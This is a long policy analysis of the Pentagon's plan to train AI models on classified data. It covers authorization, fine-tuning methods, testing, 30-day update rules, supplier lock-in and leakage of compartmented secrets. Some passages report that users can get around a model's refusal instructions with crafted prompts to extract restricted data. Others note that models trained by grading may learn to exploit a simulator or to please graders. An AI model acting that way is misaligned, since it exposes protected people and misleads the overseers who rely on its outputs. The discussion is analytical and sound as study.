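The strategy makes it much easier to get data, the first step of training. Suppose an engineer at the CDAO wants several thousand surveillance reports to fine-tune a model. The catalog shows where they are. If the office that owns them refuses to share them, it has seven days to explain why to Michael. If he finds the explanation weak, he can settle the matter or send it to Feinberg, who can threaten the office's budget. Under the 2021 rules, the office could have resisted much more easily.

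The memorandum is much less helpful on the second step. Hegseth lets the CDAO release data to "cleared users with valid purpose". The engineer is a cleared user, and improving a military model sounds like a valid purpose. An engineer from OpenAI or Google with the right clearance might also qualify, because the memorandum doesn't limit users to government staff. But fine-tuning may expose some of the reports' contents to everyone who later uses the model. If they all count as users of the data, each of them needs a clearance and a valid purpose too, and hardly anyone could use a model trained on many compartments.

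The phrase "valid purpose" makes sense for people opening files, and Hegseth may not have thought about models when he used it. It sounds looser than need-to-know, but he kept the condition that any release must be "consistent with security guidelines", so need-to-know still seems to apply. The memorandum doesn't forbid training on classified data, but it leaves unclear whether permission to release data for people to use also covers training a model on it.

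Encouragement for the training is easier to find in the strategy than authorization. Hegseth calls the data a core advantage, says it is going to waste, invites companies to help and threatens people who withhold it. Someone at the CDAO who proposed the training in February 2026 could have quoted half a page in support, but no sentence that authorized it.

NSPM-11, Trump's memorandum from June, comes closer to explicit permission than anything in Hegseth's text. It allows agencies to use "commercially or internally customized" AI where an ordinary commercial product is unsuitable for security or mission reasons, and customizing a model can include fine-tuning it. Trump also asked for a plan for high-security advanced computing facilities and promised a classified annex of his own within 90 days. But he doesn't mention training on classified data either, and his memorandum can't explain the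 plan from March because it was issued later.

The Department also remained impatient with secrecy rules. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported on an October memorandum that described outdated classification procedures as "endangering" the Department's mission. The pilot uses AI to help manage classified information, which is different from training on it, but the memorandum's complaint is very similar to Hegseth's in Texas.

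### An idea older than the strategy

The plan has some roots from before January 2026, as we would expect if the strategy is only background. Companies had already trained image-recognition models for the Department. The July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI also anticipated "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which is based on documents The Intercept sued to get. Under the contracts, the companies could receive datasets for testing their models on military tasks.

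This is suggestive, but "refinement" is as vague as "exploitation". A company can refine a model by fine-tuning it on a customer's data or by fixing the next version in response to complaints. A test dataset can measure a model's performance without being used to train it. When the Department of War announced the contracts, it said they were for developing "agentic AI workflows", which don't require training on classified data.

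A document from OpenAI's contract is more specific, but its status is disputed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) revealed that it lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI had to deliver. It describes the models as designed for national security, with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the text was a draft and that it rejected the language on refusals. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the final contract, then took that back. The heading about refining mission models reappears in the February 27 agreement, but everything under it is blacked out.

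Three weeks before O'Donnell's article, the Department had an agreement with OpenAI whose headings included refining models for national security. That makes the training plan look less like a sudden idea. It doesn't show that the refining involved classified data, since OpenAI could make a model refuse less often without using any. The February agreement also came after Hegseth's memorandum, so only the 2025 contracts can count as evidence that the plan predates the strategy.

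The strategy still matters to the training plan because Hegseth's orders directly addressed an obstacle to it. A company can't train a model on data that its owner won't release. The 2025 contracts specified what companies were to build and gave them some data for tests, but they didn't give anyone the power to make a reluctant intelligence office hand over an archive.

The evidence suggests that the strategy permits and encourages training on classified data but does not order it, and the encouragement is clearer than the permission. The Department would probably have considered the idea anyway, because companies routinely adapt models to a customer's own data and the military was already paying for some kind of refinement. After January 2026, people who wanted to try it had a much better chance of getting the data, and anyone who objected had to explain why. This conclusion could be overturned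 by a passage in the annex or by a Department document that cites the January memorandum as authority for the training.

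## How would the training work, and what could it add to the strategy's projects?

The official who described the plan to O'Donnell in March explained where the training would happen and who would own the data. We have to infer most of the training steps from how companies usually adapt a model for a customer.

| Step | What the official described | What ordinary practice suggests |
|---|---|---|
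| Move the model | A copy of a company's model goes into a data center accredited for classified projects | The company also brings training software and some general training data |
| Prepare examples | The Department keeps ownership of the data | Cleared analysts choose records and write or check the answers |
| Train | The copy trains on classified data | Engineers fine-tune it in several stages |
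| Test | The Department first tries training on unclassified material | Cleared evaluators use examples that they kept out of the training |
| Deploy | The result is a version for military use | Engineers install it on a network approved for data at least as secret as the training data |

The unclassified trial would come first. Nobody has said publicly which training methods the Department would use, who would label the data, or how good the result would have to be.

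### Choosing and labelling the examples

The second step is probably the slowest. The Decoder gives surveillance reports and battlefield assessments as examples of the data. An archive of these needs work before it can be used for training, because it contains duplicates, forms, outdated guesses and reports that later turned out to be wrong.

Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, did this work without secret data. The team, from two South Korean universities and the defense company Hanwha Systems, collected 8,119 public US military documents. They removed near-duplicates, had AI agents grade a sample of passages, and trained a small model to grade the rest. After discarding the worst 15 percent, they had about 107 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Other AI models then turned ten years of defense news and a sample of these passages into 255,000 question-and-answer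 pairs.

The Department could automate much of this too, but the programs would have to run inside the secure facility and people would still have to check them. Park and colleagues used the same method to write 8,163 test questions, but only 2,638 remained in their original open-ended form after strict filtering with GPT-5.

Images are harder to use for training than manuals because a satellite photograph doesn't contain the answers to questions about it. An old intelligence report may record that an analyst saw a missile launcher but not which marks on the ground revealed it. Someone with a clearance and the right experience may have to add that detail, which would take time away from their existing job.

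The Department could save effort by first finding out where existing models go wrong. OpenAI's February agreement lets the company place engineers with combatant commands to help staff use its system, according to The Intercept. Those engineers would be well placed to notice which tasks need better training examples, though the public parts of the agreement don't give them that job.

### Learning from analysts' answers and grades

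Park and colleagues started with a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, and trained it on the plain documents using the next-word loss explained earlier. This training mainly teaches vocabulary and facts.

They then did supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Each example pairs a question *x* with an approved answer *y*, and the training program usually computes the loss only on the words of the answer:

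*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to each word of the answer, given the question and the words before it. Suppose *x* is a photograph of a camouflage net with the question "What is under this?" An analyst has answered, "Probably two launchers, because the tracks turn too widely for trucks." Training makes that answer more probable for that photograph. After thousands of such pairs, the model should give similar answers for photographs that weren't in the training set. It will also learn any mistakes the analysts regularly make.

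Reinforcement learning uses grades instead of model answers. The model writes several answers *y* to the same question, an analyst gives each a grade *r*, and the program compares each grade with the average, *r̄*. In a simple version, it then changes each weight *w* like this:

*w* ← *w* + *η* · (*r* − *r̄*) · ∂ log *p*(*y*) / ∂*w*

If an analyst grades four answers 8, 5, 5 and 2 out of ten, the average is 5. The program makes the above-average answer more probable and the below-average one less probable, while the two 5s have no effect. This takes far more grades than analysts have time to give, so companies often train a second model to predict the analysts' grades.

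With this method, a model can find better answers than any in the archive. But it learns whatever earns good grades, and an analyst may prefer a confident, well-written assessment to a correct one full of doubts. Grading each answer against what was actually under the net would be better, but the Department sometimes learns that only weeks later from another source, and often never learns it.

Park and colleagues used a related but less demanding method, preference training, which needs only pairs of better and worse answers. They made about 19,000 pairs by having another model write deliberately flawed versions of good answers. The training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

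All of these methods can damage what the model already does well. To prevent this, Park and colleagues mixed 939,000 general examples with their 255,000 military ones in the first round of supervised fine-tuning. The size of each training step, *η*, also matters. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 40 full fine-tuning runs on a military model. In one comparison with otherwise equal settings, a step ten times larger led to about four and a half times as many errors on infantry questions. A company training a frontier model in a classified data center would probably need many attempts too, and its best engineers for the job may not have clearances.

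### What an unclassified trial can settle

Evaluators have to test the model on material it wasn't trained on, or they will mostly measure what it has memorized. Park and colleagues held back 1,200 passages for this. In a classified facility, the evaluators would need clearances, and ideally they wouldn't be the people who chose the training examples.

Testing takes time that the Department may not want to spend. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, said that military testing normally takes significantly longer than the schedules for the 2025 contracts with four AI companies allowed. She also argued, based on public results, that the companies' models at the time would probably fall short of the usual thresholds for critical military uses.

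The Department's first trial, on material such as commercial satellite images, could show whether the process works, including whether analysts label images consistently and whether fine-tuning makes the model worse at other tasks. These lessons should carry over fairly well to classified data.

The size of the benefit is much harder to predict from a trial on commercial satellite images, which could understate or overstate it. Frontier models have probably trained on many public satellite images already, so more of them may add little, while a secret archive would be new to the model. But commercial images are plentiful, and most of what they show isn't hidden. Secret collections may contain only a handful of examples of the object that matters, taken by sensors whose images look quite different, so good results on commercial images could be too optimistic.

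Tests of military decision-making have a similar weakness. *WARBENCH* (2026), an evaluation of nine leading models, warns that a model may do well in a cloud-based wargame with perfect information and still "fail catastrophically" on small hardware in combat.

### Skills and facts

The best reason to train a model on secret data is to teach it a skill that nobody can put into a document. An experienced analyst may recognize a hidden launcher from small irregularities in an image without being able to describe them. A search program can't retrieve an explanation that no one has written, but a model can still learn to recognize launchers from thousands of labelled images. Training could also help with rare signals. If a foreign radar's pulses appear nowhere in public data, a commercial model can't have learned what they look like when they are faint or mixed with noise.

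Reporting style is a weaker reason to train a model, because an engineer can usually get close to the right style the same day by putting a template and a few good reports into the model's input. Training for style makes sense mainly when a unit produces so many reports that including the samples every time becomes slow or expensive.

Training can also change how often a model refuses requests. The disputed OpenAI document obtained by The Intercept describes such a change, using the phrase "minimal refusal rates". But teaching a model to answer ordinary military questions takes realistic requests and suitable replies, most of which needn't be secret.

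For supplying facts, the evidence favors retrieval over further training. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) reviews earlier work in which retrieval added new knowledge more effectively than further training on plain text. In another study it covers, models fine-tuned on questions and answers about recent news learned little. A third found that fine-tuning and retrieval worked well together. *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?* (2025) is mostly about better ways to train knowledge into a model, but it also found that retrieving Wikipedia articles consistently improved the results. It lists retrieval's drawbacks as slower answers, a more complicated system and possible privacy risks from the separate store of documents.

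So retrieval seems to work better for new facts. It also has the advantages described earlier, such as fresher reports, sources that an analyst can check and limits on what each user sees.

*Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes several ways retrieval fails that matter for a large private archive. Search programs cut documents into passages, which separates related evidence. They return only the best few matches, so they can miss something relevant, and the passages they find must share limited space in the model's input. In the earlier example of the missile unit, a report might name the unit on page one and give its departure time on page nine. A search could return only page nine, which doesn't identify the unit. A question about every move the unit made in five years would be even harder to answer.

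Training doesn't automatically fix this. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) examines questions that require connecting several facts. It notes that supervised fine-tuning doesn't directly address how a model finds or combines outside knowledge when it answers. A better search program is often a cheaper fix. Another option, proposed in *Generation-Augmented Generation*, leaves the original model unchanged and supplies private knowledge as a compact set of numbers instead of retrieved text.

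Most of this research concerns factual questions about text, where retrieval has an obvious advantage, so it provides little evidence about whether training would help a model find a launcher hidden under a net.

The two methods are also easy to confuse in announcements. Built In's *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, from July 2025, reports that Anthropic planned working prototypes "built on DoD data", which could mean either a fine-tuned model or a system that searches Department files.

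### How well have military-tuned models done?

The most useful public test is EdgeRunner 20B, a model from EdgeRunner AI. FitzGerald and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. They used 1.6 million question-and-answer records that language models wrote from military documents and websites. They compared EdgeRunner 20B with GPT-5, then one of the best models in the world, on four sets of questions.

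Each model answered at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which gave twelve comparisons. EdgeRunner 20B won three, lost two and tied seven. On general tests such as science and mathematics, it did significantly worse than the original gpt-oss-20b in only one of eighteen comparisons.

This is impressive for a model that can run on a laptop without a network connection, but "parity", the word in the paper's title, is too strong. A tie here means only that the difference could be due to chance. On the cyber test, which had 142 questions, EdgeRunner 20B made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5 at medium effort, and that still counted as a tie. On 446 questions for combat medics, it made about 69 percent more errors at high effort, one of its two losses. On the largest test, which had 5,000 general military questions, it made about 5 percent fewer errors at medium and high effort and about 5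 percent more at low effort.

The tests are also the company's own, and it keeps them hidden for national security reasons, though US military members and civil servants can ask to audit them. The company made three of the four sets with AI help, and three Army officers checked them. A former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth from scratch. Another AI model graded all the answers.

A more serious problem is that the main results don't compare EdgeRunner 20B with the untuned gpt-oss-20b on the military questions, so we can't tell how much the tuning added. The original model may already have been close to GPT-5 on some of those questions.

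Park and colleagues also report better performance on defense questions, with general abilities remaining competitive. Their test covers doctrine and news, and its questions came from the same automated process as much of the training data. So both studies support only the conclusion that fine-tuning can make a small model good at answering questions about public military documents. Neither tested whether training on classified data makes a frontier model better at intelligence work.

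Stronger general models may well have erased the advantage on public subjects. OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5, and a frontier model can learn public doctrine from its ordinary training. In *WARBENCH*, closed commercial models consistently did better than open ones, which is consistent with general ability mattering a great deal.

The military's experience is consistent with this. In September, Emil Michael told reporters that people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic", and that Grok was much faster than either, according to Vincent. Michael was defending the Department's break with Anthropic, so he had a reason to praise the replacements. But he attributed the difference to newer models with different strengths and didn't mention training on classified data.

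A better general model also makes better use of the documents a search program gives it. But even a better model can't learn a signal that appears only in secret archives. Any lasting advantage from training on classified data is therefore most likely to be in skills that depend on such material. Even then, engineers would have to repeat the training for each new model.

### The precedent of Project Maven

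The Department has trained AI on military images before. Project Maven, which began in 2017, developed computer-vision models to find objects in drone and satellite footage. The basic method was supervised training, much like the fine-tuning described above. People marked vehicles and buildings in the images, and engineers trained models to do the same in new ones.

Maven is a good argument for using the military's own data. Ordinary photographs rarely show trucks as a military sensor on a drone records them, so a model trained only on those photographs would start out poorly prepared to analyze drone footage. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, military leaders credit Maven with greatly reducing the time it takes to find and strike targets. The institute adds that many claims about how effective military AI is remain untested, and that errors can lead a system to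 mistake civilians for targets and overlook real threats.

Maven was still much less accurate than human analysts in the 2024 figures mentioned earlier, so years of work with military footage didn't guarantee good results. We can't tell from those figures how Maven would have done without that footage, which is the comparison that matters most.

The number of targets Maven could process rose fivefold after the Department added Claude. This complicates the case for the training plan because, as far as is publicly known, Claude could read classified data but had not trained on it. The increase therefore seems to have come from a general model working with the output of other systems. However, the figure measures only how many targets Maven could process, not whether they were correct.

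Maven is also an imperfect precedent for the new plan because a vision program has a narrow job. It labels an object in an image as a truck, and a person can look at the image and disagree. A language model trained on surveillance reports might give a fluent explanation that combines incomplete or inaccurate details from several cases. An explanation is more useful than a label when it's right, but much harder to check.

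### Where secret training data might help

Aalok Mehta, the former Google and OpenAI policy lead who discussed the plan with O'Donnell, cautioned that outsiders can't know which tasks need classified data. The examples that would answer the question are secret. Outsiders can only compare what each project is supposed to do with what training is good at.

The case for training on classified data is probably strongest for Open Arsenal, because it depends on technical intelligence. Measurements of radars and missiles are among the data least likely to be public. A model trained on many past measurements and analysts' conclusions from them might recognize a variant of a known radar sooner.

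But the project is supposed to work in "hours not years", and a weapon that troops captured yesterday won't be in the training data. The model would need the new measurements in its input. Training on older cases could teach it how to analyze those measurements, and retrieval could supply similar files. For a narrow job such as sorting radar pulses, a small specialized program may do better than a language model.

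In the Department of War's memorandum, Agent Network covers everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so what training could add depends on the task. Classified training data could help an agent recognize a target from faint clues or use military software whose commands and data formats aren't public. The agent should look up the current positions of friendly units, ammunition stocks and the rules for using force rather than rely on its training, because these may change while it is working.

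The Department could also train agents on which targeting options commanders accepted in the past. The records for this already exist, but a commander may accept a bad option or reject a good one for reasons that weren't recorded. An agent trained on those choices would learn to propose options that commanders tend to approve, which aren't always the ones that work.

Ender's Foundry, the simulation project, suits reinforcement learning better because a simulator can grade thousands of attempts without waiting for an analyst. Classified data would matter because a model trained in a simulation with inaccurate missile ranges would learn the wrong tactics.

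However, much of that data belongs in the simulator. If engineers know a missile's true range, they can enter the number, and no language model has to learn it. Training the model on secret records seems more useful when it plays the role of an opponent, since assessments of how foreign commanders behave are hard to reduce to numbers. The risk is that the model learns to beat the simulator by exploiting its mistakes. Results from real exercises would help to catch this.

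GenAI.mil has the weakest case for using a model trained on classified data, at least in its present form. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the version of ChatGPT the Department added on August 31 was approved for unclassified work after months of security testing. A model trained on secret data wouldn't belong on that system. Hegseth did promise GenAI.mil "at all classification levels", so a future classified version could use such a model, but summarizing a document or drafting an email rarely requires knowledge found only in secret archives.

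GenAI.mil's users have more basic complaints. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official couldn't connect GenAI.mil to other programs, use it inside an email inbox or build agents with it. GenAI.mil users had reportedly built many custom agents by August, so the official may have meant agents that can act in other programs. Letting the models work with people's email and files would probably help most staff sooner than training on classified data.

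## Can trained models keep up with a 30-day update rule?

Trained models probably can't keep up if engineers have to train every new model on classified data before anyone uses it. Hegseth writes in the Department of War memorandum that the Department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He makes deployment within 30 days of a model's public release "a primary procurement criterion", so a company that needs four months to deliver a new version should lose business to one that needs four weeks.

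Hegseth doesn't say whether "deployed" means on one network or on all of them, and he doesn't mention models with extra training. The CDAO could therefore meet the deadline with the ordinary commercial model and deploy a version with extra training months later. But analysts who relied on that version would be using a months-old model, which is what Hegseth wants to stop.

The order to buy AI systems with open interfaces raises a similar problem. Hegseth calls the approach "Modular Open System Architectures" and wants the Department to be able to replace parts "at commercial velocity". A trained language model can easily meet the technical requirement because it takes in and returns text like any other language model, but the Department loses the training when it replaces the model.

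### Why the training stays behind

The adjustments that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights are useful only with those weights. Another company's model usually has weights with a different structure, so the adjustments can't be applied to it. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) write in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* that developers must redo specialized fine-tuning for every new base model, the model they start from.

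They then tested a shortcut for two versions of the same model. They subtracted the old base model's weights, *m*, from those of its fine-tuned version, *m*′, and added the difference to the new base model, *n*:

*n*′ ≈ *n* + (*m*′ − *m*)

This takes no further training, and it can work very well between closely related models. In one experiment, five snapshots from the training of a single small model served as five versions. The last snapshot answered 65.5 percent of school mathematics problems correctly. Applying the fine-tuning changes from the snapshot just before it raised the score to 77.1 percent, slightly better than the 75.5 percent from fine-tuning the last snapshot directly. Applying the changes from the earliest snapshot instead lowered the score to 19.6 percent.

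So the shortcut might help when a supplier makes a minor update, but it could ruin a model after a major one, and it can't move training from an OpenAI model to a Google model. *Efficient Model Development* deals with small models that anyone can download. Engineers would also have to test the combined model like any other. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025), which proposes a similar transfer method, warns that models updated this way need continued monitoring and validation.

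### How quickly do new models reach classified networks?

The best public record comes from Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its government clouds and has become much faster at delivering them. DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) reported in May that GPT-4 was in Microsoft's top secret cloud, almost 14 months after its public release, but officials still couldn't use it because it lacked accreditation. Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025) reported that Microsoft's OpenAI service had authorization at every classification level by April 2025.

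GPT-5.2 reached the secret and top secret clouds on January 15, 2026, according to Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026). That was 35 days after OpenAI released it on December 11, five days over Hegseth's limit, even though Microsoft says it sped up the release because government customers asked it to. Commercial customers wait far less. They could use GPT-5.5 one day after its release, according to Windows Report's *GPT-5.5 is Now Available in Microsoft Foundry for Enterprise Use*.

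It is unclear whether Microsoft has kept up this pace. In *Azure Government*, an analyst's guide last updated in August 2026, Sanfilippo (2024) still listed GPT-5.2 as the recent addition to the classified clouds and wrote that the arrival of new services was not "entirely predictable or assured". In September, Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced GPT-5.6 for its government cloud but did not mention the secret and top secret ones. Newer models may have reached classified users by another route, since Emil Michael said that month that Maven users had seen newer versions of ChatGPT.

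Even unclassified systems can miss the 30-day deadline. In June, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) gave a date that OpenAI's product missed by almost two months. The Department signed up eight companies for its classified networks in May, but *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Federal News Network, 2026) noted that nobody had said when their models would be available there.

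All of these are ordinary models. Training on classified data would add at least one step, and probably lengthen others.

### A worked timeline

In the table below, a company releases a model on day 0. The numbers are illustrative because neither the Department nor the companies have published a schedule for the training. The steps for the ordinary model add up to 35 days, to match GPT-5.2. The middle column assumes that the training data is ready and that each step starts when the previous one ends.

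| Step | Ordinary model | Trained model | Trained model by day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to the classified network | 5 days | 5 days | 3 days |
| Fine-tuning | none | 21 days | 7 days |
| Evaluation | 10 days | 21 days | 10 days |
| Security approval | 20 days | 30 days | 10 days |
| In use on | Day 35 | Day 77 | Day 30 |

Three weeks of fine-tuning allows a few failed attempts, though FitzGerald and colleagues needed more than 40 runs for a much smaller model. Evaluation takes longer than for an ordinary model because testers have to test the new military skills and check whether training damaged the general ones. Approval also takes longer because the weights contain classified information.

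To meet the 30-day deadline, the Department would have to cut the time for fine-tuning by two thirds, evaluation by about half and approval by two thirds. No single cut would be enough. Without security approval, the trained model would still arrive on day 47, and with instant fine-tuning it would arrive on day 56.

If the company released a new model every 60 days, roughly OpenAI's pace from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, analysts using trained versions would never have the latest model, because the delay would recur with each release. The first trained model would enter service on day 77, when its successor had been public for 17 days. It would stay in use until the trained successor was ready on day 137, and by then the company would have released a third model.

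Fine-tuning and its extra tests add time, so a trained version will be later than an ordinary one unless engineers get a head start. This would be true even if every number in the table were more optimistic, though AI tools may well speed up the testing.

A company could provide a head start by handing over the model before its public release. In this example, a head start of 47 days would make the trained version ready on day 30, which would meet the rule because the 30 days count from the public release. But companies often change a model until shortly before they release it, and they might be reluctant to put an unreleased model in someone else's data center.

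### What can engineers reuse?

Developers can reuse most of the expensive work when they switch models, because the training examples aren't tied to one model. Park and colleagues could train a different model next month with the same training material, software and test questions they used for Qwen3-8B. The Department likewise wouldn't have to choose and label all its classified examples again.

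Some of the work must still be repeated for each new model. Park and colleagues trained their model in four rounds, using a smaller step size each time, and a new model may need different settings. Half of their test categories cover defense news, which goes out of date, as intelligence does. The old questions may also be too easy for a stronger model, in which case the test would no longer show whether the training helped.

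Engineers can also make the training itself cheaper with small add-on weights. The most common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Much of a language model consists of large square tables of weights. LoRA leaves each table *W* alone and trains two thin tables, *A* and *B*, whose product the model adds to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000 weights, less than 1 percent as many. Training them takes much less memory, and engineers can store them separately from the model. But *A* and *B* only work with the *W* they were trained with, so a new model needs a new pair. Training *A* and *B* instead of *W* also doesn't shorten the 51 days of evaluation and approval in the example.

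Shared approvals could save more time. An Authorization to Operate (ATO) is an official's decision that a system is secure enough to run. Hegseth wants "rapid ATO reciprocity", meaning that one office accepts another's approval instead of repeating the review. If five offices would each take 30 days to review the same trained model, reciprocity could let four of them skip the review, though the first would still need its 30 days.

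The Department can also approve the tools in advance. According to Microsoft (2025), its software for training, retraining and deploying models, including open-source ones, had authorization in the secret and top secret clouds nine months before Hegseth's strategy. An office using it wouldn't need to build and approve a new training system for every release. Someone would still have to decide whether each set of weights was safe to use, which is harder to standardize.

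### Depending on one supplier

According to Vincent, Michael told journalists at a conference in September 2026 that the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model", whatever people thought of its dispute with Anthropic, the model's maker. He said that if that model had fallen behind, troops would have been stuck with a worse model than the best available. He wanted several models because the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week".

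He had been making the argument since the spring. Fortune (2026) quoted him describing a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders realized how much they depended on one software company. The War Department's May announcement of the eight suppliers promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock".

Michael had an interest in presenting the break with Anthropic as good management, but his point about the market is sound. It is also a reason not to rely heavily on training. If the lead really changed hands every month, it would change hands twice before the trained model in the example came into use on day 77.

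The Department learned in 2026 how hard it is to replace even an ordinary model. A senior official conceded to Axios that removing Claude would be massively disruptive (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). Unnamed sources in *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* expected the military to need three months or more to get an equally powerful tool on its classified networks. The head of one contractor told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Air Force Times (2026). Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven because Maven used prompts and workflows made with Claude.

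*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, an article in Scientific American, quotes a source close to Palantir who called swapping models "simple". But security reviews, connections to other software and users' habits slowed the switch. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

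Michael, however, said in March that workflows were "very similar" across models and that he expected minimal disruption, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO 'pretty confident' about life after Anthropic* (2026). By September he said the move was about 90 percent complete, with Maven finished months earlier. This suggests the longest estimates were too pessimistic, at least when the president has set a deadline. But as far as is publicly known, Claude had not been trained on classified data, so the Department did not have to repeat any such training on a new model.

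In March, Michael also suggested that the leading models might converge as they learn from similar uses, which would make them easier to swap. Training one of them on classified archives would make it harder to replace. The better it became at a task that no other model could do, the more the Department would lose by dropping its supplier. If the Department owned the data, it could train a replacement, but analysts would have to work without that capability until the new model was ready.

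Retrieval avoids much of this problem because an office can replace the model and keep the kind of secure document library that German (2026) describes in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*.

The Pentagon could also train several suppliers' models on the same data. This would guard against losing one of them, but it would multiply the testing. If three companies each release a model every 60 days, a new one arrives every 20 days on average. An evaluation team that needs 21 days for each model would keep falling further behind.

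The Department could also train open-weight models itself, since anyone can download them. It could start on day 0 without waiting for a company's engineers, and it would keep the trained version even if it fell out with the developer. However, Qwen3, which Park and colleagues used, comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the Pentagon is unlikely to want to build on a Chinese model. There are American open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but commercial models did better in the military decision tests described earlier. An open model trained on classified data might still outperform them at a narrow task.

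A sensible compromise would be to install ordinary models from several suppliers as fast as possible, and retrain only when an older trained model still outscores them on secret test questions. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a small model for different languages, the older fine-tuned model scored 43.2 percent on a Turkish test and its ordinary successor only 27.7. In Sinhala, the ordinary successor scored higher, by 33.0 percent to 29.0.

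## Can a trained model keep its secrets, and who may accept the risk?

Aalok Mehta, the former AI policy lead at Google and OpenAI, told O'Donnell in March that he worried more about a model shared by several offices than about a leak to the public internet, which he thought a well-built facility could largely prevent. If the shared model were trained on reports from human sources, it might give an operative's name to an office that has no need to know it.

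A model trained on classified data can leak secrets without being hacked. For example, an officer with a valid clearance might ask an ordinary question and get an answer that includes a name from that data.

Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gave a similar example in the Fortune article by German. An analyst who works on Iraq should not read covert sources' reports on Chinese military technology. But if the analyst's AI assistant had been trained on the whole agency's files, the analyst could ask it for the real names of sources in Asia. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," Raymond said. He runs Unstructured, a company that prepares files for secure retrieval, so he gains if agencies choose retrieval over training. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, now at a Washington think tank, sees the same problem. She calls it a "Catch-22" because a model trained on enough information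 to be useful also contains too much of it.

Leaks like these can happen because trained weights carry no labels showing which compartment a secret came from, and engineers would struggle to add them afterwards. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it is nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge cleanly from a model's general abilities without damaging the model. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025), which uses government clearance levels as its first example, warns that access controls "can completely break down" when people with different permissions share a fine-tuned model.

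One way to limit leaks is to tell the model who is asking and instruct it to refuse when necessary. Jayaraman and colleagues accept that this stops some leaks, but users can get around such instructions with carefully worded prompts. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) reports that models may seem to respect access limits and then fail on real data or detailed policies. The Department may also want fewer refusals overall, judging by the disputed OpenAI document that The Intercept obtained. It would be hard to train a model to refuse almost nothing except what each user shouldn't see.

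### How much do models memorize?

The risk depends on how much of its training data a model retains, which is less than a full copy, and how much of that it reveals.

The best-known estimate of how much a model can keep comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small models from scratch on random sequences, which contain no grammar or facts to learn. If a model predicts such a sequence better than chance, it must have stored part of it. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it carried 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits of information. The amount memorized is the number of bits that the model saves:

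*m* = 704 − (−log₂ *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the trained model gives to the whole sequence. As the team added more sequences, the total rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. If the same held for fine-tuning, 100 million trainable weights could store

100,000,000 × 3.6 = 360,000,000 bits = 45 megabytes

That is about 15,000 pages of plain text. It's tiny next to an intelligence archive, but it's a very long list of names.

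The calculation shows what might fit, but a real model could hold a quite different amount. Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training models with at most about 20 million weights for a million steps on data that could only be memorized. Real reports are repetitive and easier to compress, so more pages might fit. But models trained on ordinary text memorized less of each passage as the dataset grew, because they used more of their capacity for general patterns.

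Fine-tuning often uses the LoRA method described earlier, which trains only a small set of add-on weights. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured 2 to 3.4 bits per add-on weight, which would make the total 25 to 43 megabytes. A test with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per weight, or 10 megabytes. So 45 megabytes is near the top of the range, and the evidence supports no estimate more precise than "tens of megabytes".

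A model can store a secret without revealing it. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four small models, with each appearing between 1 and 50 times. They then checked which ones each model would reproduce for a user who already knew the surrounding text.

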